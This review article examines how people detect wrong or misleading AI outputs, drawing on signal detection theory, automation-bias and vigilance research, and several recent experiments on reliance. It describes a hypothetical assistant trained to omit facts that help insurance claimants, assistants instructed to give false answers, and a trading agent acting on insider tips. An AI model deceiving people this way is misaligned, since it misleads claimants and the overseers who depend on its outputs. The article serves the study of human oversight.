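# How Well People Detect Misleading AI Outputs Over Repeated Use

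## What counts as noticing a misleading output, and how is it scored?

Employers, regulators and developers expect the people who use or oversee AI systems to notice when an output is wrong. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight that reliably reduces risk in high-risk uses (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024, *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*). Evidence on whether people can provide such oversight comes from several fields. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have observed operators supervising automated equipment for decades. Psychologists of perception developed ways to score how well a person picks out occasional signals from noise. Researchers in human-computer interaction now apply both to AI advice. These fields use some of the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined before the figures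 can be interpreted.

A hypothetical reviewer at an insurance company reads about 200 one-page summaries of claim files a day, written by an assistant built on a large language model (a system that learns from text and writes text in reply). She passes each summary on or flags it for correction, and can open the original file with one click to compare. She compares often in the first week. After some months of little trouble with the assistant, she rarely opens a file. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency, meaning reduced checking of a system that has usually worked.

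### Wrong, misleading and deceptive outputs

A misleading output is one likely to leave its reader with a false belief, whatever the cause. If a summary gives the wrong date for an accident and the reviewer would believe that date, the output is both wrong and misleading. A date of 31 February is wrong but not misleading, because nobody would believe it. A summary can also mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, if it leaves out that the policy lapsed a week before the accident, the reviewer may believe that the claimant had cover.

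A deceptive output is a misleading output from a system that someone instructed or trained in a way that favours the false belief. Suppose the insurer had trained the assistant with a reward that rose whenever reviewers denied a claim, and the assistant had learned to omit details that helped claimants. Those omissions would be deceptive whether or not the assistant intended to mislead. Because the definition depends on how the system came to produce the output, a reviewer cannot tell an accidental omission from a rewarded one by reading the output.

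Experiments mostly test whether people notice wrong answers, because these can be checked against an answer key. Scoring a true but misleading summary requires someone to judge what a reader would believe after reading it. The basic score is the error catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that a person rejects or corrects.

That score records what a person did, which may differ from what they noticed. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified 216 images with advice from a mock AI whose errors the researchers had planted. Participants followed 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the incorrect advice, so by the usual scoring they caught 55% of the errors. Some of those catches required no doubt about the AI, because a participant who could already see that a face was a genuine photograph would say so whatever the advice. Partly for this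 reason, participants had classified the same images without advice in an earlier session, so the researchers could measure how far the advice changed each person's answers.

### Trust, reliance, suspicion and vigilance

How often the reviewer opens a file is a measure of behaviour, and it can diverge from the attitude toward the assistant she would report in a questionnaire. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is acting on the system's output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action unless something gets in the way, as it often does. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it. The insurance reviewer may distrust the assistant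 but pass its summaries anyway because 200 are due by five o'clock.

Questionnaires are a risky substitute for watching what people do. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) sorted people by their scores on a scale of complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, the reverse of what you would expect from the scale's name.

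Suspicion is a person's belief about how likely the source is to be misleading her. She can state this probability, or a researcher can infer it from her behaviour. If she deals with several agents, she can assign a different probability to each. Suspicion can also coexist with trust. Peters and Scharlau treat trust and distrust as two dimensions rather than the ends of one scale, so a user may rely on an AI while double-checking some of its output, which is roughly what the insurer hopes its reviewer will do.

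The word "vigilance" has two meanings in this literature. In human factors, it means sustained attention when watching for something rare. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, trace that research to Mackworth's clock task, in which observers watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements and detected fewer of them over time, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. In the psychology of communication, vigilance (often "epistemic vigilance") means checking whether a speaker is competent and honest. Peters and Scharlau use the word this way when they list vigilance with scepticism and wariness among the marks of distrust. A reviewer can be attentive without being suspicious, or suspicious but too tired to read carefully.

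### Calibrated trust

Lee and See focused mainly on calibration, the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can actually do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. In their example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

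Lee and See added two refinements to calibration, which is a coarse standard alone. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. If an update cut the assistant's error rate from 20% to 1% and the reviewer's trust barely moved, her trust would have poor resolution. Specificity is how much a person's trust depends on the particular function or moment. A reviewer with high functional specificity trusts the assistant on dates and distrusts it on policy exclusions. A reviewer with high temporal specificity becomes warier in the week after a software change.

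A reviewer can be perfectly calibrated and still not know which summaries are bad. If 95% of the day's 200 summaries are sound and she believes exactly that, she knows only that about ten are bad. Specificity narrows the search when errors are concentrated in one kind of claim, but she has to read the summaries to find the other errors.

Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A long run of good summaries gives her evidence about the system's performance but much less about its purpose, which is what would distinguish a deceptive system from a merely fallible one.

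Automation bias means following automated advice despite contrary evidence (a commission error) or failing to act because the system gave no prompt (an omission error). A claims reviewer makes a commission error if she approves a claim because an AI summary lists flood damage as covered, even though a letter in front of her contradicts the summary. She makes an omission error if she never looks at a suspicious invoice because the assistant, which is supposed to mark such invoices, left it unmarked. Omission errors are awkward to score because there is no statement for her to reject, so a researcher has to count the missing alert as an output.

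### Signal detection theory

A person may catch many errors because they can tell misleading outputs from accurate ones, or merely because they flag a lot of outputs. An error catch rate alone cannot show which is true. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*), separates the two.

Each of the reviewer's decisions has one of four outcomes. Flagging a misleading summary is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound summary is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate, or error catch rate, is the share of misleading summaries she flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound summaries she flags. These two rates cover all four outcomes, because the miss rate is 1 minus the hit rate and the correct rejection rate is 1 minus the false alarm rate.

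The theory supposes that every summary gives its reader some evidence that something is wrong, such as an odd figure or an unexplained name. Misleading summaries give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap, because a sound summary of a strange claim can seem wrong and a smoothly written error can seem fine. The reviewer flags any summary whose evidence exceeds a certain level, called her criterion. Wixted stresses that no rule fixes where the criterion should be; instructions, incentives and time pressure can all move it.

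To turn rates into distances, the theory assumes that the evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve for each kind of summary, with the same spread. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of such a curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas:

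d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d′, is how much more misleading the average misleading summary seems to a reader than the average sound one, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reader cannot tell the two kinds apart. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between those two averages to the reader's threshold for flagging a summary. A reader with a higher c needs more evidence before flagging, so they flag fewer summaries of both kinds.

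Sensitivity (d′) depends on the material a person has available as well as on the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that treats monitoring as signal detection, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely from whether the overseer can detect them. Without the claim file, the reviewer's d′ for a plausible wrong date falls to about zero, however hard she concentrates.

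### A worked example

Suppose the reviewer reads 1,000 summaries in her first week, and 50 of them contain an error that would mislead her. She flags 30 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 sound summaries. In a later week with the same mix, she flags 20 misleading summaries and 38 sound ones. The last column of the table shows a different later week for contrast.

| | First week | Later week | Contrast |
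|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries flagged (of 50) | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Sound summaries flagged (of 950) | 95 | 38 | 95 |
| Error catch rate | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.03 |
| c | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Share of all decisions correct | 88.5% | 93.2% | 87.5% |

In the first week, 10% of the sound summaries exceed her threshold, so the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average sound summary. Since 60% of the misleading summaries exceed it, the threshold is also 0.25 below the average misleading summary. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore 1.53. Their midpoint is about 0.77 above the sound average, and c, the threshold's distance above that midpoint, is 0.51.

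By the later week she catches a third fewer errors, but d′ is still 1.50, so she tells good summaries from bad almost as well as before. She has become less willing to flag summaries. In the contrast case she catches the same 40% of errors but raises as many false alarms as in the first week, and d′ drops to 1.03, which means she has become worse at telling good summaries from bad. The error catch rate alone would not distinguish this loss from a change in threshold.

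Which remedy could work depends on whether a reviewer's criterion has risen or her sensitivity has fallen. A reviewer whose criterion has risen can catch more errors if her employer persuades her to flag on weaker evidence. If her sensitivity has fallen, she can follow the same advice, but she will catch more errors only by raising more false alarms than she did at the start. Stanislaw and Todorov use the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. They attribute the decline mostly to a change in criterion, though which component changes with time on task remains in dispute. They also describe how radiologists learned to adjust their criterion deliberately, by examining every image with a low threshold and then re-examining the positive ones with a high threshold.

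The theory also doesn't show that the later week is worse. The reviewer misses ten more errors but spares her colleagues 57 false alarms, so the change is worse overall only if one missed error does more harm than 5.7 false alarms. That seems likely if the error is a wrongly refused claim, but not if it is a misspelt street name. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking as telling correct advice from incorrect, likewise finds that no single level of readiness to accept advice is best in every case. Readiness to accept the AI's advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can do harm when the person is more accurate.

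### What overall accuracy hides

The bottom row of the table shows that the share of correct decisions rises from 88.5% in the first week to 93.2% in the later one, even though the error catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. Sound summaries outnumber misleading ones by 19 to 1, so a small improvement on the sound ones outweighs a large loss on the misleading ones. Accuracy can also stay level while detection gets worse. If the reviewer had flagged 20 misleading summaries and 85 sound ones in the later week, ten extra misses would have cancelled out ten fewer false alarms, leaving her accuracy at 88.5% while d′ fell to about 1.09. A reviewer who flagged nothing would be correct 95% of the time. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

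The problem remains even when the two kinds are equally common. Wixted compares two people in a memory test with 25 old faces and 25 new ones. One correctly identifies 84% of each kind. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for 74% correct overall. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they distinguish old faces from new ones about equally well, and their scores differ because the second person is readier to say "old".

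Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found something similar with AI assistance. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either alone or with one of four kinds of help based on GPT-4 output. Overall accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion (c) did. The three groups that received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people working alone, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower. The fourth group, which could explore the evidence but received no recommendation, had a criterion close to that of the unaided group. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Each person completed only ten test trials, so the individual estimates are rough.

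In that experiment, "yes" meant "the theme is there", not "the AI is wrong", so a lower c meant that participants more readily believed a theme was there. In *Beyond AI advice*, "yes" means accepting the advice, so a credulous person has a negative c. On the scale used for the insurance reviewer, "yes" means flagging, so a credulous person has a high c. A published c is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what "yes" meant. Stanislaw and Todorov also warn that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the sign of c.

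### Conditions for a usable score

d′ separates sensitivity from criterion only if its assumptions hold, including that the evidence from misleading summaries varies as much as the evidence from sound ones. If it varies more, d′ will shift when only the criterion has moved. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to test for equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend asking people to rate their confidence instead of answering yes or no, which yields several pairs of rates and makes the test possible.

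Scores are also imprecise when errors are rare. With only 50 misleading summaries a week, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.19, and even the fall from 1.53 to 1.03 is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference. Many experiments show each participant far fewer than 50 errors. Someone who catches all five planted errors has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The common correction replaces the rate with (n − 0.5)/n, here 90%, so a perfect record on five errors is scored the same as catching 45 out of 50. Peters and Scharlau showed participants much more correct advice than incorrect, so they used a Bayesian model to make their estimates reflect the extra uncertainty.

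Very cautious people are also hard to score. A drop in sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. But Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that if false alarms start near zero, they can barely fall, so a stricter criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity. This often happens in classic watch-keeping tasks, where targets and responses are rare.

All these measures require the researcher to know which outputs were wrong. In an ordinary office nobody knows this, and the reviewer seldom gets ground-truth feedback, which means being told the correct answer after deciding. Researchers usually solve this problem by planting errors or using questions with known answers. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, which applies signal detection theory, participants validated information that an AI system had extracted, a task close to the insurance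 case.

A study must also include correct outputs. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. He gives the example of a memory test made up entirely of faces the person has seen before, on which someone with no memory at all gets full marks by saying "yes" every time. An experiment that shows people only wrong AI answers has the same flaw. A catch rate of 40% might come from a reviewer who flags 4% of correct summaries (d′ = 1.50) or from one who flags 40% of everything (d′ = 0).

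## How often do people catch a wrong AI answer?

In recent experiments, people who received a wrong answer from an AI system usually accepted it. The share of wrong answers they rejected varied widely. It was about one in five among people who asked a chatbot for help with a reasoning question, and about four in five among people who had watched the relevant part of a video themselves. Most of these experiments took about an hour or less, so they don't show how months of use affect people's ability to detect errors.

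### Judging questions that a model gets wrong

The widest set of judgements comes from a study of AI oversight, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), in which 416 online workers made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Three people answered each question alone, three others answered it with one kind of AI help, and three more answered it with a second kind.

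The questions came from eight datasets. In one, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. In others, they judged whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The rest tested factual and cultural knowledge, reasoning, and judgements about bias.

The researchers looked for datasets on which both people and models make mistakes, rather than planting errors, and required a screening model to score below 70%. As a result, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models they studied, got about 35% of the questions wrong. By contrast, only 5% of the summaries the insurance reviewer saw were bad.

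The first kind of help, called Top-N, showed the rater up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument in its favour. The rater did not see the model's confidence. Shi and colleagues wanted to test whether seeing alternatives would help people recognise that the model's preferred answer was wrong.

The second kind, called iterative subtask delegation, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to split each question into smaller ones. The model answered each small question several times, and its confidence was measured by the share of answers that matched. The rater could edit a prefilled answer when confidence was high, but had to supply the answer when it was low. The model then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a draft for the rater to review.

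For scoring, Shi and colleagues used the most common answer among the three raters as the "committee" answer. They then sorted the questions by whether the model had answered them correctly on its own.

| Kind of help | Questions | Committee alone | Committee with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-N (Sonnet) | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% correct | 20.6% correct |
| Top-N (Sonnet) | Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
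| Top-N (Sonnet) | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Subtask delegation (Gemini) | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Subtask delegation (Gemini) | Gemini right | 78% | 89% |
| Subtask delegation (Gemini) | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Committees working alone answered 127 of those correctly, but committees with Top-N help answered only 71. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the committees with help also gave about 48 more correct answers on the 653 questions that Sonnet had right. Those 48 answers add nothing if a reviewer's job is to correct the model, because the model already had them right.

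These percentages only approximate error catch rates. People working alone never saw an AI answer, so 36.7% is how often they were right where the model was wrong. The model was also judged wrong based on its answer in a separate test, which was not always the advice a rater saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the model could search the web in the separate test but not when helping raters. That difference may explain part of the worst result for Top-N, a fall of 26.3 percentage points on one set of factual questions.

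Offering alternatives did not work as the researchers had hoped. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was correct, raters picking from the list chose the correct answer only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the reply-preference questions. They could not see which candidate the model had ranked first, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. The model's argument for its top candidate may have been more persuasive, or the wrong answer may have looked better to people too.

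People usually had little to do under subtask delegation. On the cultural questions, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

One deception question shows how Sonnet's help could change people's judgement. A trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips. According to the answer key, this message is not deceptive, and all three people working alone agreed. Three others read Sonnet's arguments for both answers, and all of them called the message deceptive, which was the answer Sonnet favoured, though they were less confident than the people working alone.

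### Unsafe plans

The robot tasks most closely resemble a safety check. When a detailed plan was unsafe, committees working alone judged it correctly 89.7% of the time. Accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

If refusing a plan counts as flagging it, raters with help flagged a smaller share of both the unsafe plans (hits) and the safe ones (false alarms), so they were less inclined to flag plans in general (a higher criterion). They may also have been worse at telling unsafe plans from safe ones, but a drop in both rates is not enough to show whether they were.

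Sonnet was more permissive than people to begin with. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved, committees working alone refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that committees accepted. Sonnet did better on safe tasks, accepting 15 that committees refused, while committees accepted one that Sonnet refused. A cautious person who takes advice from a permissive model will refuse fewer safe tasks but accept more unsafe ones.

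### Why a human reviewer can add something a second model cannot

A human reviewer can be useful without being more accurate than the model, as long as the two make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how much mistakes overlap with a correlation coefficient that is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.41 between committees working alone and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

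A perfect selection rule would pick the correct answer whenever at least one of two sources gave it. Such a rule would score 78.1% to 79.1% when choosing between a committee and a model, but only 74.9% when choosing between the two models. Real rules fell far short of this. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and answer source, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better source on its own.

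A reviewer who starts to repeat the model's errors is less useful as a second judge, even if her overall accuracy improves. It is therefore important to know whether the model's help caused the change.

### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that the differences between conditions are not causal estimates. Within a dataset, each person worked under only one condition, but the records don't show whether people were assigned at random, so one group may have been more careful than another. On the robot tasks, 11 people made all the unaided judgements, while 21 used Top-N and 43 used subtask delegation. A few unusually cautious people could account for much of the 89.7%.

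The two kinds of help also used different models, so any difference between them could come from either the method or the model. Some of the answers treated as correct are also debatable. On the reply-preference questions, raters had to guess which reply a user had preferred without seeing the earlier conversation.

Still, with both kinds of help, accuracy fell on the questions the model got wrong and rose on those it got right, for individual raters as well as committees. People following the model's advice would produce this pattern. Differences in care alone would not easily produce it, because more careful people should do better on both sets of questions.

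The raters, who earned $15 for a session of about an hour, had little at stake. The instructions for the robot tasks banned outside help. Other instructions did not specify whether raters could search the web, and nobody knows how many did.

### Asking a chatbot for help

The two groups with help received it whether or not they wanted it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, some of whom could decide when to consult a chatbot.

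The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A person can check an answer like this with simple arithmetic and no outside source.

The researchers used hidden instructions to randomly vary whether the chatbot answered correctly. Participants consulted it on more than half the trials. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

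In other words, participants caught about 20% of the wrong answers and rejected about 7% of the correct ones. Treating the whole group as one reviewer gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with about 1.5 for the insurance reviewer, and a c of about 1.1. Participants could tell wrong advice from right advice only weakly, and they needed a lot of evidence before they overruled the chatbot.

The 20% covers only the trials where people chose to ask. Someone who already knows the answer has less reason to open the chat, so these were probably the questions people found harder. They might notice an error more often on a question picked at random.

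Shaw and Nave call this behaviour, adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, "cognitive surrender". In the first experiment, people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The chatbot was wrong half the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*, so on a simple average it seems to have raised accuracy by about 5 points. The researchers accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and the gain would be larger with a more accurate chatbot. But people did worse in the cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones a human check is supposed to catch.

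One later experiment added time pressure, and another added incentives and feedback on each question. Both changes affected how well people did, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had given them a wrong answer. People who trusted AI more, or who scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice.

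### Giving up on "I don't know"

A reviewer who is unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this option, with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that are rarely described online because a language model is likely to invent answers about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

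In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. About one in ten requests to the live model failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers recorded in advance. In the repeat, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could ask it.

In the next experiment, participants in some groups gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore made money on average only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. People with access to AI still declined only 2% of the questions. They got 17% right and 81% wrong, for a loss of about 38 cents over the six questions. People without AI declined 21% and got 33% right, for a loss of about 8 cents. The basic payment reported for the study was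 £0.30.

People were more confident with AI but less accurate. In the groups with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Some people must have accepted the AI's wrong answer when they already had the correct one or could have worked it out.

Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI for help on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44. In the next experiment, which repeated the payment rule with every question, the share of questions declined by people with AI rose from 2% to 8%. That was still far below the 41% declined by people with the same incentives but no AI.

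In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so nobody could avoid seeing it. Without money at stake, participants got 7% of the questions right and declined to answer 1%, so they rejected at least 8% of the wrong advice. With money at stake, they got 14% right and declined to answer 7%, so they rejected at least 21%. The true rates may be higher, because a person can reject the AI's answer and then make a different mistake.

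Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. Many will have used assistants that usually answer factual questions correctly, and the researchers found that several stronger models often got most of these film questions right. Deferring may therefore have been reasonable, even though the experiment was designed so that it would lead people to wrong answers. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

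The participants' confidence is harder to defend, because someone who reasonably takes a chance on an unfamiliar tool should still be fairly unsure of the result. They could presumably have looked up the films online, but the researchers did not record whether anyone did.

### When the evidence is on the same screen

For *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people nine questions each over three rounds. Each round included three YouTube videos on one topic, such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Exactly one of the videos contained the answer to each question, so everyone could check. The short videos lasted less than a minute and the long ones between one and five minutes.

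One group had only the videos. A second group also had a chat assistant, built on Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos. A third group had the same assistant, but the researchers instructed it to give plausible false answers in the last round, when over 90% of its responses were wrong. These outputs were deceptive in the strict sense, but the experiment did not test whether people can tell deception from an honest mistake.

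The researchers also recorded whether each person had played more than half of the segment that contained the answer. For long videos, people who had watched the segment got 86.2% of the answers right without an assistant and about 81% with the deceptive one. People who had not watched it got about 50% right without an assistant and about 20% with the deceptive one. For short videos, accuracy among those who had watched the segment was 9.4 points lower with the deceptive assistant.

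In the round with false AI answers, participants gave 45% of their answers on short videos, and 60% on long ones, without having watched the relevant segment. They had a reason to skip the video, since AI help made people about 10% faster with short videos and 25% faster with long ones across the experiment. The assistant had also just given good answers for two rounds, which may have made participants less careful. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

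Møller and colleagues did not assign people to watch or skip the video, and those who watched may have been more careful in other ways, so the gap between about 81% and 20% does not measure the effect of watching alone. But hearing the correct answer in the video gives people a good reason to reject a false one. Without it, they have only the assistant's word and can catch the error only if the answer sounds odd.

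### Do experts do better?

Specialists can recognise errors that laypeople have no means of spotting, but evidence from medicine suggests that expertise does not fully protect them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on how AI suggestions affect people who read mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were incorrect, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The readers had the evidence in the image and did not need to look anything up.

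Sánchez reports that in a 2025 randomised trial, erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy.

Researchers can't ethically give doctors false advice about patients in their care, so experiments like these use simulated or past cases. With real patients, a doctor might check more carefully because someone could be harmed, or less carefully at the end of a busy clinic. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

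Wrong advice can mislead doctors even if AI improves their work overall. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 participants, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. These rates don't measure how readers responded when the AI was wrong.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial covered by the review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have rejected correct answers, and others may not have written prompts that produced them. A general warning to distrust the model would not have helped in either case.

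### Why the rates do not average into one number

The four experiments with usable figures differ in what they count, where the errors came from and what people could do about them.

| Study | Result on wrong answers | Source of the errors | Means of checking | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 21% to 22% correct with AI help | The models' own mistakes, on datasets chosen for difficulty | The material in the question; web use unknown | $15 for about an hour |
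| Shaw and Nave | 20% rejected, when people asked the chatbot | Hidden instructions, on half of the trials | Working through the problem | Incentives in one of three experiments |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | At least 8% rejected, or 21% with money at stake | Recorded errors, on every question | Outside sources; use unknown | Nothing, or 10 cents an answer |
| Møller and colleagues (long videos) | About 20% correct without watching, 81% after watching | Instructions to give false answers in the last round | Videos on the same screen | An online task with no real-world consequences |

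Several of the results are close to 20%, partly by coincidence. Shaw and Nave's figure is the share of wrong advice that people rejected after choosing to ask for it. Shi and colleagues' figure is the share of questions that a committee got right when the model, tested separately, had got them wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer and replacing it with another wrong answer counts as a success only on Shaw and Nave's measure.

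Even within one experiment, the overall rate depends on how many people check. With long videos and the deceptive assistant, 60% of answers came from people who had not watched the segment, which gives an overall accuracy of about 44%. If that share had been 30%, with the same assistant, the same false answers and the same accuracy in each group, overall accuracy would have been about 63%.

The errors tested are also not a fair sample of those people meet in ordinary use. Researchers will find a higher catch rate if they pick obvious mistakes than if they instruct a model to write plausible ones. Marcoccia and colleagues showed people only wrong answers in most of their experiments, so their results give no false alarm rate.

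To estimate how often the insurance reviewer catches errors, her employer would need to test her on errors the assistant actually made, mixed with correct summaries so that about one summary in twenty is wrong, as usual. During the test, she would need to have the claim files one click away and her usual five o'clock deadline.

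## What happens to detection during a long watch?

People who watch for rare signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, often within the first half hour. Psychologists have known this since the 1940s, but they still dispute whether the decline is in the watcher's ability to tell signals from everything else, their readiness to report one, or how much of the time they are looking. The answer affects how far the finding applies to someone who reads AI output for hours.

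### Mackworth's clock

Research on long watches began with British airborne radar operators who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines during the Second World War. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

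In his 1948 experiment, Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a hand that moved in regular steps, like the second hand of a clock, against a plain white background. The watcher had to report each time the hand jumped two steps instead of one, which happened about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Over a two-hour watch, at one step a second, the watcher saw about 7,200 movements, including about 48 double jumps, and could not look at any movement twice.

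Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly until the end of the watch. Later experiments with many other tasks found a similar curve. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. The curve describes groups, however, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that few individuals follow it closely.

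Mackworth also looked for ways to restore detection. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour rest, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, detection declined much less among people who got a 30-second interruption every five minutes than among people who watched without a break.

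### A stricter criterion or lower sensitivity?

Mackworth's main result was that the detection rate fell, which could be due to lower sensitivity (d′), a stricter criterion (a higher c), or both. Two papers in 1963 reached opposite conclusions about which one causes the fall.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while d′ stayed the same. Oddly, detections did not fall in their study, so there was no decline to explain. In 1965 they ran another study, using a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally slightly brighter. After each flash, people said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. Again, d′ did not fall.

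Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor used a clock hand that moved continuously except for occasional brief pauses. They found that d′ fell as the watch went on, even when people knew how the signals were distributed.

One objection to their result is that a false alarm rate requires a count of non-signals, and a continuously moving clock hand provides no obvious one. Researchers therefore have to assume how often watchers decide whether they have seen a signal. Jane Mackworth (1965), in *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task*, tested whether this assumption had produced the result. Housewives in separate booths watched the clock for an hour and responded whenever they saw one of 180 pauses. In one group, detections fell from 76% in the first ten minutes to 58% in the last ten. The group's false alarm rate at the end was 0.5% if watchers made a decision every 0.17 seconds,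 and 19% if they made one every five seconds. d′ fell under both assumptions, by 0.65 and 0.86 respectively, so the choice of interval had not created the decline.

Her figures also show the criterion, c, rising from about 1.0 to 1.2 with the shorter interval. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and part of the dispute is about how much each contributes.

Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett proposed instead, in 1963, that watchers stop paying attention. They may look away, or keep their eyes on the display while thinking about something else. During these lapses they report nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall.

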